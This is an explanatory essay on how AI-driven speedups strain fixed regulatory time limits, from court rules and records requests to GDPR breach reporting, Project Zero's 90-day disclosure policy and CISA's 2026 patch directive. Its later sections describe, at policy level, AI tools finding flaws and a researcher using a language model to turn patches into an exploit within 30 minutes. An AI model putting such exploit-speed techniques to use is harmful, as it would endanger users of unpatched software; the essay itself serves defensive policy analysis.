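# Fixed time limits in regulation when AI speeds up the regulated activity

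## What does a time limit in a rule assume about speed?

A time limit is a period or date that a rule sets for some act, such as thirty days to appeal, a year between vehicle inspections, or three days to report a leak of personal data. Most of these limits rest on an estimate, often unstated, of how long people need to complete the activity. That duration, called the activity's process time, can change while the limit stays the same, and AI is now changing it quickly and unevenly. Software that drafts, searches, writes code or looks for security flaws can cut weeks of work to hours for a party that uses it, while an official, judge or competitor on the other side who does not use it works no faster than before.

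When one party to an American federal lawsuit serves a document by post and the recipient has a set number of days to answer, the recipient gets three extra days. This assumes that letters take about three days to arrive. In 2001 the rules first allowed electronic service and gave its recipients the same three days, although transmission "seemed virtually instantaneous even then", as the rules committee later conceded in a note to the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. One reason was that a message might arrive late, or an attachment might not open on an incompatible system. Another was that electronic service needed the recipient's consent, which a lawyer who distrusted the technology might have withheld without the extra days.

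By 2016, when the committee dropped the three days for electronic service (they still apply to post), better technology and more practised users had removed most of these worries. The rules had allowed the three days for fifteen years, even though electronic delivery took seconds. The allowance was sensible for at least some of those years, because it covered more than delivery time.

### The kinds of time limit

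The three added days lengthen a *response deadline*, which is the longest time a party may take to act. For example, U.S. federal agencies have 20 business days to respond to a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to government records. The agency gets that time to find the records and black out what the law exempts, such as trade secrets. A response deadline protects whoever is waiting, in this case the person who made the request. It can also protect an opponent. In a law review footnote, Wistrich lists common time limits, including the thirty days for filing a notice of appeal in federal court. The loser has a month to decide whether to appeal, and after that the winner can rely on the judgment.

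A *waiting period* is the shortest time that must pass before someone may act, or before an act takes effect. Some U.S. states make couples wait a day or more between collecting a marriage licence and marrying, which gives them time to reconsider. When Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act in 1996, it gave agencies time to prepare. The U.S. Department of Justice explained at the time that many of the changes would take effect after 180 days, and those on time limits and backlogs after a year. A waiting period protects people who did not choose the timing, so its length should depend on how fast they can read, prepare or object, regardless of how fast the party that wants to proceed can act.

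The most important waiting period in regulation is the *comment period*. An agency publishes a proposal and cannot make it final until the public has had, say, sixty days to respond. Those sixty days are the minimum time the agency must wait and the maximum time a town council has to object, so the limit depends on guesses about how fast each can act.

A *review interval* is the time between two required reassessments. Cars in Great Britain need a roadworthiness test every year once they are three years old. The test protects other people on the road, and the interval spares the owner from more frequent tests. A yearly interval depends on brakes and tyres wearing out slowly. If they went from sound to dangerous in a month, a yearly test would catch few of them in time.

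Some limits are calendar dates on which a duty begins or a power ends. The REAL ID Act of 2005 required U.S. federal agencies to stop accepting driver's licences that fall short of certain standards. Its start date gave states time to redesign their licences and drivers time to replace them, but not nearly enough. The enforcement date was pushed back to May 7, 2025, 17 years after the first deadline according to *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024). End dates protect people from a rule or an office-holder that has outlasted the original reasons. A U.S. president's term ends after four years, and a law with a "sunset" clause lapses unless the legislature renews it, by which time the legislature has some experience to judge by.

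### Where the numbers come from

A time limit can be set by timing the activity and adding a margin. The allowance for post comes close to this, as a rule of thumb, but limits often differ much more from the time the work takes. In 1974 Congress gave agencies their first specific deadlines under the Freedom of Information Act, with a basic limit of 10 business days. Two decades later agencies were receiving almost 600,000 requests a year. The House committee's report on the 1996 bill, in the records of the U.S. Congress, describes backlogs of years at some agencies and attributes them to a shortage of staff. Congress doubled the limit to the present 20 business days, as the government page *Electronic FOIA Reading Room (E-FOIA)* records.

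Oddly, the limit went up just as one part of the work was speeding up. The bill was mainly about electronic records, and the committee observed that software could often search them faster than people could search paper. A longer limit makes sense if staff were the bottleneck, but 20 days is hardly a better estimate than 10 when the backlog is several years long.

The 72-hour limit for reporting personal data breaches in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came out of bargaining. In 2012 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed that companies report every breach to regulators within 24 hours of learning of it, if possible. A working party of the Council, where the member governments sit, wanted to limit the duty to breaches likely to affect people "severely", as Out-Law News reported. The European Parliament approved its own version in 2014, and the Council adopted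 another in June 2015. The three institutions then negotiated a common text, and Bloomberg BNA dates their agreement to December 15, 2015.

That is still the law, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a limit of 96 hours, and only for breaches likely to create a high risk, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, a page by the security company Bright Defense. The Commission had first proposed 24 hours. The 24, 72 and 96-hour limits look more like results of negotiation, which also covered which breaches count, than successive measurements of how long a company takes to work out what an intruder stole.

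Other time limits are chosen to fit the calendar. Short periods in American court rules used to be round numbers such as 10 or 20 days, as Cooley's law firm note *A Matter Of Time* (2009) describes for bankruptcy cases. The civil and criminal rules also excluded weekends and holidays from any period under 11 days. One federal appeals judge complained in 2005 that a ten-day period always lasted at least fourteen days, and once a year sixteen. The U.S. Courts' *Summary of Time-Computation Amendments to the Federal Rules* quotes the complaint and describes the change that followed. From December 2009 the courts would count every day, and the drafters reset periods of less than 30 days to multiples of seven so that a period would end on the same day of the week it started. In the bankruptcy rules 5 days became 7, 10 became 14, 15 became 14 and 20 became 21. The drafters wanted to make periods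 easier to count and to avoid shortening anyone's time by accident, so any error in the old periods about how long a motion takes to prepare carried over into the new ones.

Drafters also copy numbers from one law to another. The three days allowed for post appear in the federal criminal rules as well as the civil ones, and when the civil drafters extended them to electronic service in 2001, the criminal drafters followed in 2002. Congress amended 28 statutory provisions to accompany the courts' changes of 2009, in some cases only to keep the statutes consistent with the rules. Copying helps lawyers, who have fewer numbers to remember and are less likely to lose a case by miscounting. But it also carries the assumption behind the original number over to an activity that may run at a different speed.

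Some time limits are closer to promises than to estimates of how long the work will take. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, points out that Congress has limited information when it sets timetables for agencies, and that political expediency sometimes makes them too short. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act called for more than 400 new rules within one year. By May 2023, nearly thirteen years after the Act, agencies had written 224 of them, not all final. Congress also gave the Coast Guard one year to write standards for tank monitoring devices after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

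Agencies often miss their deadlines. Wu cites data showing that agencies finished 386 days late on average, and an audit of the Clean Air Act showing that the Environmental Protection Agency had missed 256 of 338 deadlines. Sylvester reports that agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half of those that Congress had set. When agencies miss more than half their deadlines, it is hard to believe that anyone set them mainly by asking how long the work takes, although a missed deadline doesn't prove that the limit was wrong, since agencies also dawdle.

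### Numbers that do other work

Gersen and Posner (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that a law's timing can matter as much as its content, because it determines whether the benefits come sooner or later, and so which citizens, private groups and officials gain. If a new safety standard for ladders starts in one year instead of five, manufacturers lose four years of cheap production, and the people who would have fallen in those years benefit. The two sides might agree on how long it takes to retool a ladder factory and still fight over the date. Doubling the limit for records requests likewise gave agencies ten business days that requesters lost.

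Gersen and Posner also argue that timing rules can reduce agency problems among lawmakers and counteract bad habits of deliberation. Agency problems arise because legislators act for the public, and committee leaders for their colleagues, but either may have interests of their own. A compulsory pause between a bill's introduction and the vote, for instance, makes it harder to slip a favour past people who would object if they had time to read the bill. The right length for the pause then depends on how long opponents need to notice the favour and organise against it, and hardly at all on how fast anyone can draft a bill.

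The same reasoning applies to the deadlines that Congress gives agencies. Gersen and O'Connell (2008) note in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* that Congress delegates decisions because agencies know more than it does. It can rarely dictate what an agency should decide, but it can dictate when. Because agencies have limited staff, a deadline moves people from work without a deadline to work with one, so Congress can use it to set priorities. In their data, deadlines appear to speed agencies up only modestly, and agencies under deadline appear to issue interim final rules more often, departing from the usual procedure of taking public comments first. Many courts excuse this. A short deadline can therefore draw an agency's attention to a subject but reduce public consultation beforehand.

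Congress can put more pressure on an agency by setting a *default outcome*, which takes legal effect if the time runs out without a decision. American lawyers call the harsher versions "hammers". Under one such hammer, the agency's proposed rule takes effect automatically. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 1993), which advises on agency procedure, warned that unrealistic limits on rulemaking lead either to hasty rules or to missed deadlines that undermine respect for the process. Wu would rather reward punctuality, by having courts review a rule less strictly if the agency finishes on time. Under either scheme, Congress uses the time limit mainly to push the agency to finish, and only secondarily to forecast how long the work will take.

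Start dates can also serve political purposes. Legislators may refuse a difficult reform that begins today but accept the same reform if it begins later, an idea that Fagan, in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, takes from Daniel Herz-Roiphe and David Singh Grewal. Fagan and Levmore, in *Legislative sunrises*, add that a distant start can keep lawmakers from knowing who will benefit. Their example is an agreement, made before either party knows which of them will fill the posts, to create new federal judgeships after the next presidential election. That delay has to last until after the election, however quickly the courts could find offices for the new judges.

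All this complicates the case for changing a time limit whenever the regulated activity speeds up. If AI halves the time an agency needs to find a file, the limit now allows too many days for searching, but the speedup doesn't affect any days that Congress added to win votes or spread the cost. Gersen and Posner show what a timing rule can accomplish, but it doesn't follow that anyone chose a particular number that carefully. The drafters who changed 15 days to 14, for example, were considering only the days of the week.

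### Late laws and outdated numbers

Writers on law and technology have mostly worried about a different gap, the tendency of lawmaking to lag behind the technology it governs. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) used the phrase *The Pacing Problem* as the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, and it now stands for this lag. They argue that the gap is widening because science and technology have accelerated while legal and ethical oversight has slowed.

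David Collingridge described a similar dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. According to a study of regulatory timing summarised by Bocconi University, companies can deliberately make reversal harder, for example by integrating two platforms right after a merger. The case for acting early is stronger where they can do this.

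The pacing problem is that the law arrives late. But a time limit can go wrong even when the law is already in force and plainly covers the activity, and everybody obeys it. The court rules of 2001 explicitly covered electronic service and got only the length of time wrong.

Courts can often extend an old rule to a new thing without waiting for the legislature. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) counts methods for adapting existing rules to new technological conditions among the law's strengths. A judge can decide that the word "vehicle" covers an electric scooter, or that a delay was "undue" given the tools now available. A limit of seventy-two hours leaves far less to interpret, so somebody with the authority to replace it has to do so, usually through the same slow procedure that causes the pacing problem. In the case of electronic service, the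 change took fifteen years, though hardly anyone would have called it controversial.

Something like Collingridge's dilemma also applies to the choice of time limit. Lawmakers set the limit when they know least about how fast the activity will become. By the time they know, companies have hired staff, signed contracts and built software around the old limit, and will resist a new one. An outdated limit is also easier to overlook than a missing law, because compliance rates may still be excellent. A company that reports a breach after 71 hours has met a 72-hour deadline, even if an intruder now needs only one hour to do all the damage.

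## How does a faster activity defeat a fixed time limit?

An intruder who needs only an hour finishes before the deadline. A speedup can also give an office more cases than it can answer on time, let too much change between two reviews, or make a rule obsolete before it takes effect. The effect depends on who has become faster, and sometimes a limit still works because the faster party has to wait for somebody else.

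### Harm arrives before the deadline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule gives companies 14 days to fix a known security flaw in their software. Attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, a working method of attack that uses the flaw. If both start on the same day, a company that takes the full 14 days still finishes with 16 to spare. If AI then cuts the attackers' work to one day, the same company, obeying the same rule, is open to attack for 13 days. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, uses this formula:

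exposure = max(0, fix time − attack time)

The "max" means that exposure is zero whenever the fix comes first. When the attack time halves from 30 days to 15, exposure stays at zero, and nobody counting break-ins would notice that the safety margin has shrunk from 16 days to one. When the attack time halves again, to 7.5 days, exposure rises to six and a half days.

Exposure can never exceed the fix time, so once attacks take a day, speeding them up further adds less than a day of exposure. Shortening the deadline then has a much larger effect. Cutting it from 14 days to 7 reduces exposure from 13 days to 6, whereas the same cut would not have reduced exposure when attacks took 30 days.

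AI can speed up the defenders too, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) suggests that it may help them most where it shortens the time to a fix. If both sides become ten times faster, a fix takes 1.4 days and an attack takes three, so a company that fixes the flaw promptly is as safe as before. But the law still allows 14 days, and a company that takes all of them would be exposed for 11.

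The formula also assumes that both sides start at the same moment, but often they don't. Android phones run a version of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. When Linux developers publish a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, but phone owners have to wait for the fix to reach their phones. *Aftershock* (2026) traces most of this delay to the step between Google's common Android kernel and its Pixel phones. The study found 397 combinations of a flaw and a software version with some exposure when counting from the Linux fix, but only 188 when counting from public disclosure of the flaw. A deadline that starts at disclosure doesn't account for any head start attackers already had.

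### Submissions outrun the office that must answer

Imagine a records office that clears 100 requests a day, usually receives 90, and must answer each within 20 working days. Requesters start using AI to write their requests, and 120 a day arrive. The backlog then grows as follows:

daily growth in backlog = arrivals − capacity

The backlog grows by 20 requests a day. A new request waits for roughly the backlog divided by the number of requests cleared per day. After 100 working days the backlog is 2,000, the wait is 20 days, and the office starts to miss its 20-day limit, although the staff are working as fast as ever. Doubling the limit to 40 days, much as Congress doubled the limit for federal records requests in 1996, would postpone the first missed deadline by another 100 working days, but the backlog would keep growing.

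Counting submissions can understate the problem, because AI can also make each one longer. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, therefore multiplies the number of submissions by the time a reviewer needs for each, and compares the result with the reviewer time available. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, though one month is weak evidence of a trend. Naito calculates that if the total work kept growing by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity would delay overload by only 2.6 years.

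Waits lengthen well before arrivals exceed capacity, because cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. An official with nothing to do on Monday can't use those hours on the cases that arrive on Thursday. The less slack there is, the longer each cluster of cases takes to clear. In the simplest textbook queue, with one official and random arrivals:

average wait = time per case × load ÷ (1 − load)

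Load means arrivals as a share of capacity. If an examiner spends five working days on an average case, a new case waits five days before the examiner opens it at 50% load, 20 days at 80%, and 45 days at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% takes only an eighth more cases but more than doubles the wait.

*Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) gives a similar illustration, in which raising the load from 30% to 75% makes the average wait seven times as long. A few very hard cases among many easy ones make waits even longer. If cases varied as much as the sizes of Linux fixes do, the examiner's waits would be 2.6 times as long under Beale's formula.

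A large office with many small cases can run much closer to capacity than a lone examiner before delays become a problem. *Claims processing and costs under capacity constraints* (2024), a mathematical study of insurance claims, shows that when many independent claims arrive at random, no substantial backlog appears until load is almost at capacity. By the textbook formula, the office that clears 100 requests a day would keep people waiting about a fifth of a day at 95% load. It would therefore have almost no warning before demand exceeded its capacity.

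Real queues are less regular than these formulas, but they show a similar pattern. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) examined 1,672 resolved issues from Apache, a family of open-source software projects. The mean resolution time was 10.7 times the median, so a few issues took very long to resolve, and delays tended to be longer when backlogs were larger. Queueing may not explain all of that. According to the study, sorting cases by urgency can protect a small group of important ones, but it doesn't raise the number that staff can finish.

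An overloaded office can still meet its deadlines if it does less work on each case. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, which are on average less likely to be valid. Something similar may have happened at Linux. Beale compared fixes to older code in April to September 2025 with the same months of 2026, after AI tools had come into wide use. The number of fixes tripled, from 4,498 to 13,562, and the share with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7%. Yet the median time from writing a fix to accepting it rose only from 4.8 days in 2025 to 5.2 in the later months of 2026, so a check for delay alone would have missed the drop in recorded testing.

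People may also give up waiting, which makes a backlog look less serious than it is. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models workers who lose their jobs to AI and have to go through a system with limited capacity before they can find new ones. In one version of the model, faster adoption of AI raises the share who leave the labour force from 8% to 26%.

### Too much changes between reviews

A yearly test suits brakes and tyres because they wear out slowly. Suppose instead that a regulator checks a bank's lending software every January, and that the number of loans the software approves without human help has a doubling time of four months, meaning that it doubles every four months. The growth between reviews is:

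growth = 2^(T/D)

T is the review interval and D the doubling time, in the same units. With a yearly review and a doubling time of four months, the activity doubles three times between reviews, so a thousand loans a month become eight thousand. The growth is about 3.3-fold if the doubling time is seven months, and twofold if it is a year. These figures are invented, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the best AI systems as improving significantly from month to month, so a yearly interval may be long for them too.

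Most of the growth comes late in the year. With a four-month doubling time, the bank's software goes from four thousand loans a month to eight thousand between September and the next January. Reviewing twice a year would still allow 2.8-fold growth between reviews. A regulator who wanted no more than a doubling would need to review every four months. For a regulator that supervises 300 banks, that means 900 reviews a year instead of 300, and a backlog will build up unless its own work speeds up as well.

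Assuming that a doubling time will last is also risky. Beale found that in the third quarter of 2026, older Linux code was receiving fixes at about three times the historical rate, after allowing for better record-keeping. The 2026 data fit exponential growth with a doubling time of 170 to 220 days, but they also fit a straight line and a curve that levels off. Extended to the end of 2027, these three projections give about 25, 8 and 5 times the normal rate, respectively. A regulator who relied on the exponential curve might schedule far too many reviews.

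Doubling the activity does not necessarily double the danger. If the software makes eight times as many loans and the same proportion go bad, the bank has eight times as many bad loans, but it may also have eight times the income to cover them. The formula is most useful when the reviewer has measured something close to the harm.

### The subject changes before the rule starts

A yearly review at least gives the regulator another look. With a fixed start date, lawmakers may write requirements years before anybody has to follow them. One simple way to count the change in between is:

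product generations that pass = time until the start date ÷ time between generations

Suppose lawmakers give manufacturers five years to prepare for a rule, and a new generation of the product appears every five years. The rule will then apply to the next generation, which the drafters can reasonably hope to foresee. If AI helps developers release a new generation every six months, ten will have appeared by the time the rule takes effect, and its requirements may describe a product that nobody makes any more.

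The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products containing software, is a possible real case. The European Commission proposed it on September 15, 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its main duties apply from December 11, 2027. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that the Act rests on four unstated assumptions:

- Finding security flaws takes slow, skilled human work.
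- A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it goes on sale.
- Attacks are rare enough to notice.
- Fixes keep pace with discoveries.

The second assumption shows the problem most clearly. Subject to a risk assessment, the Act requires products to have no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. If an AI agent finds a previously unknown flaw a week later, the product becomes easy to attack, although neither the product nor its certificate has changed. Mayoral-Vilches considers the last three assumptions broken but the first only strained, because the Act lets companies prioritize the flaws they find.

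That verdict may be too harsh. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops AI security agents, and the paper recommends such agents as the remedy. The lawmakers also had two years between ChatGPT's release and the Act's entry into force in December 2024, so the proposal's early date doesn't fully excuse them. And the Act requires manufacturers to fix flaws "without delay", which can require faster fixes in 2027 than it did in 2022. The start date causes the most trouble where the Act specifies a particular test or measure.

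Computing thresholds are one such measure. Some AI rules require extra safeguards for models trained with more than a set amount of computing. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, developers can now also improve a model by using more computing when it answers questions, which a training threshold doesn't count.

A rule's start date can also become later than manufacturers need. If AI lets them redesign a product in one year instead of three, a three-year wait leaves customers without the protection for two years longer than necessary.

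### When another step sets the pace

Making one step faster may hardly change the time the whole job takes. If a step takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, and the steps follow one another, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives the example of a step that takes 20% of a job's time. Making that step 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. Even if the step were instant, the job would be only 1.25 times faster.

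The same arithmetic limits how much AI can help the imaginary records office. If searching takes 20% of staff time and becomes 20 times faster, the office can clear about 123 requests a day instead of 100, just enough for the 120 that arrive. If arrivals rose to 126, no search software could keep the office within the 20-day limit, because reading and blacking out documents would alone take more time than the staff have.

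Speeding up one step can slow the whole process if the next step is already at capacity. In a simulation of software teams, *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) found that once code reviewers were fully occupied, writing code faster did not increase the number of planned releases and made each change take longer. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes that organisations test for this by finding the part of the work that already produces more than the next part can absorb. The same test would help someone decide which time limit to change.

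Drug development shows how a time limit can still work after a large speedup. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waits 30 days. The trial may then go ahead unless the FDA puts it on hold.

AI has made the work before that application much faster. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico Medicine used AI to discover rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, in about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years. But the company's chief executive told reporters that after discovery "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The company identified the drug's target at the end of 2019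 and hopes for approval in September 2030.

That is nearly eleven years, and the 30-day wait is less than 1% of it. If discovery had taken the usual time and everything else had stayed the same, the total would have been closer to fourteen years. Making discovery about three times faster therefore shortened the whole process by only about a fifth. The final trial lasts 52 weeks, and finding the molecule by computer doesn't make patients' lungs respond sooner. An FDA doctor also needs as much time as before to read the safety data, and the 30-day wait protects patients by providing that time, so the limit still fits.

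The longer delays fall outside the FDA's 30-day review. *Operation TrialBlazer*, a plan from the U.S. health department (HHS), reports an average of 380 days between a company's request for a preliminary meeting with the FDA and its application. The FDA is now running a pilot scheme to speed up early trials. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* observes that the scheme is less about the 30-day review than about what happens before it. Ethics reviews, contracts and hospital preparation can also delay a trial afterwards.

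The limit could still fail if companies used the speedup to develop more drugs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the general point that people can use AI agents to take on more routine work in the same time, instead of finishing the same work sooner. If applications tripled, the FDA would face the records office's problem with a more dangerous default outcome, since a trial that nobody had time to examine properly could begin after 30 days. The agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, as Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported. AI might speed up its reviewers too, but turnover among its leaders had left the pace of its own AI plans uncertain that July, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

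## Why were deadlines for fixing software flaws cut to days?

Once an attacker knows of a software flaw, very little holds up an attack. On June 10, 2026, the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for civilian federal agencies, gave those agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. The limit for the worst flaws had been 30 days in 2015 and 15 days in 2019. One reason CISA (2026) gave was that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch (an update that removes a flaw) comes out.

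A month earlier, a security researcher had argued that AI had also undermined an older limit, the 90 days that software makers customarily get to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details.

### From discovery to exploit

Typically, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software. The vendor writes and releases a patch, users install it, and the finder publishes the technical details. Attackers can start building an exploit as soon as they learn of the flaw, whether by finding it themselves, working it out from the patch, or reading the published details.

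Two time limits apply. The disclosure period, which is mostly a matter of custom, runs from the finder's private report of the flaw to the vendor until the flaw is published. It is a response deadline for the vendor, who should have a patch ready by then, and a waiting period for the finder. The patch deadline is the time an organisation has to install the patch, and it is compulsory for U.S. civilian agencies.

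AI can make a disclosure period too long by making it likely that other people will find the flaw while the vendor is still working on it. It can also make a patch deadline too long, because attackers may be able to use AI to turn the patch into an exploit before users have installed it.

### Ninety days for the vendor

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has the best-known disclosure period. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero waits 30 days after the patch before publishing the flaw's details, so that users have time to install it. For example, if a vendor releases a patch on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, although a vendor that expects to finish within another 14 days can ask for a 14-day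 extension.

Project Zero shortens its 90-day limit to seven days, with three days' grace, if it finds that attackers are already using the flaw. The shorter limit makes sense because secrecy protects users only from people who don't yet know about the flaw.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the names of the vendor and product and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. Tim Willis, who announced the trial, explained that a patch often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may fix its driver, the software that operates the chip, months before a phone maker includes the fix in an update. Early notice lets the phone maker know that a flaw has been reported. The same terms apply to Big Sleep, a Google project that uses AI to find flaws.

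Project Zero thus tried to reduce the delay without changing its 90-day limit, which was still in place in June 2026. A shorter limit for the chip maker would do little about the phone maker's share of the delay, and the *Aftershock* study found that most of the delay in Pixel phones came at such a later step. But early notice doesn't help if attackers find the flaw themselves in the first few weeks.

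### Do the assumptions behind 90 days still hold?

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argued in May 2026 that four assumptions behind the 90-day limit do not hold. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarises his argument and the three cases he offers against them.

The first two assumptions are that the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has noticed it, and that anyone else will take a while to notice it. In April Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop complete purchases without paying, and learned that ten people had already reported it in the previous six weeks. A staff member who sorted the reports said that once one person uses an AI tool to find a flaw, many nearly identical reports arrive within days. Anand asks how many others found the flaw and did not report it.

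The eleven reports settle the question for that flaw, but they are weaker evidence about flaws in general. Many people would look for a way to shop for free, with or without AI, while two people are much less likely to find the same obscure mistake in a chip driver. Comparing the share of all reports that duplicate an earlier one before and after AI tools became common would be better evidence. Even then, the number of people who find a flaw and don't report it would be a guess.

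The third assumption is that the vendor has a comfortable head start. Anand cites a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag as a counterexample. Hyunwoo Kim, who found it, had agreed to give the distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, five days to prepare patches. Within hours, other people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw published it. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

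Secrecy clearly failed in that case, even though the vendors had been promised only five days of it. But the timing was unusual. A week earlier, another team had published a serious Linux flaw found with a one-hour AI scan, so many people were presumably searching Linux at the time. A flaw may stay secret longer in software that gets less attention.

The last assumption is that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. Anand used a language model to turn several published security patches for React, a popular toolkit for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Such work used to take experienced engineers days. React's public code makes changes easier to study than in a closed product, and Anand has more than a decade of experience, but an attacker who took ten times as long would still finish in five hours.

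This example is the most alarming of the three, but it has little bearing on whether vendors should have 90 days to write a patch. The speed at which someone can exploit a patch matters only after its release, when Project Zero keeps the details private for 30 days. If attackers can learn all they need from the patch, withholding the details protects users very little, and the only real protection is to install the patch quickly.

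Anand wants vendors to treat critical flaws as emergencies as soon as they are reported, and wants finders to press for shorter disclosure periods. Whether a shorter period helps depends mainly on how fast vendors could work if they had to. Suppose a vendor could write a patch in 20 days but takes 80 because nobody objects. A 30-day limit would bring the patch forward by at least 50 days. But if the vendor really needs 60 days, publishing the flaw on day 30 would reveal it to attackers 30 days before a patch was ready.

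The second outcome becomes less bad as more attackers find flaws on their own, because they then learn less from publication. So Anand's first three points strengthen the case for a shorter period, though they don't show how long it should be. AI may also help vendors write patches faster. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) introduces an article in which Melissa Hathaway calls for sustained investment in automated repair and for governments and vendors to coordinate patching on a large scale.

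Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier's post, wrote that AI is mostly finding variations on familiar mistakes that vendors should have fixed decades ago. If he is right, there will be a great deal of repair work at first and then much less, so a permanently shorter disclosure period would be an odd response to a temporary increase in reports. Robinson gives no data, but Beale's figures on Linux fixes don't rule out his view, since they fit a curve that levels off as well as one that keeps climbing.

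### Federal patch deadlines before 2026

CISA can impose patch deadlines on civilian agencies through binding operational directives (BODs), which don't cover national security systems or private companies. The first such deadline, set in 2015, gave agencies 30 days to fix a critical flaw in an internet-connected system after the flaw appeared in a weekly report.

In 2019 CISA's *BOD 19-02* cut the limit for critical flaws to 15 days and added a 30-day limit for flaws rated "high", the next level down. It also started the count earlier, when a scan first detected the flaw, even if nobody had told the agency yet. CISA explained that attackers had become more skilled and persistent, and that the average time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation was falling. Faster exploitation, which CISA would link to AI in 2026, was therefore already a reason for shorter deadlines in 2019.

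The 30-day limit set in 2015 seems to have had some effect, because CISA reported a substantial decrease in the number of critical flaws that stayed open for more than 30 days. But the same programme also brought regular scans and reports to agency leaders, which may have helped as much as the limit did.

CISA's *BOD 22-01*, issued in November 2021, took a different approach by setting up a catalogue of flaws that reliable evidence showed attackers had exploited. Agencies had two weeks to fix each one, or six months if the flaw's identification number dated from before 2021. CISA pointed out that attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of all publicly known flaws, so agencies could spend months fixing dangerous-sounding ones that no attacker would ever use.

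The same document contains figures on how fast attackers were. Of the flaws that they exploited at all:

- they were using 42% on the day of disclosure
- they were using 50% within two days
- they were using 75% within 28 days.

The 42% is partly circular, because people often learn of a flaw by noticing an attack that uses it. But the figures still show that two weeks was slow even in 2021, before today's AI models existed. A flaw also entered the catalogue only after attacks had begun, so the limit could not prevent the first attack. In Faghani's formula for exposure, the attack time was already zero, so every day an agency took to patch was a day of exposure.

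CISA could already set a shorter limit for flaws that posed a grave risk. When the security company runZero wrote about the new directive in June 2026, 31 flaws in the catalogue had three-day deadlines. CISA turned this exception into a general rule.

### The directive of June 2026

The new directive replaced those of 2019 and 2021. It came a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI, whose priorities CISA said it reflected. As CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains, the deadline for a flaw now depends on four questions:

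- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

The severity ratings that determined the deadline under the 2019 directive no longer affect it. CISA publishes answers to the last three questions, and each agency must answer the first for its own systems. The 16 possible combinations of answers lead to the following limits.

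| Time limit | Flaws that receive it |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | In the catalogue and gives total control, if the system is also exposed or the attack can be automated |
| 3 days | Any other flaw that meets three conditions |
| 14 days | In the catalogue but meets no other condition; or meets any two conditions except the pair in the next row |
| 60 days | Exposed only; automatable only; or automatable with total control |
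| Next scheduled major upgrade | Meets no condition, or only total control |

Press reports differed on how many of the four conditions a flaw must meet for the three-day limit to apply. WIRED's *CISA Tells US Agencies to Fix Security Bugs* (2026) and CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* both gave the example of flaws that meet all four. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reported that three were enough.

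The Record was right. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide for people who apply the directive, lists all 16 combinations of conditions, and they match the copy of the directive's table in InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*. The three-day limit applies to all five combinations in which at least three conditions are met, and to no others. Meeting a fourth condition can add the check for intruders but never shortens the limit.

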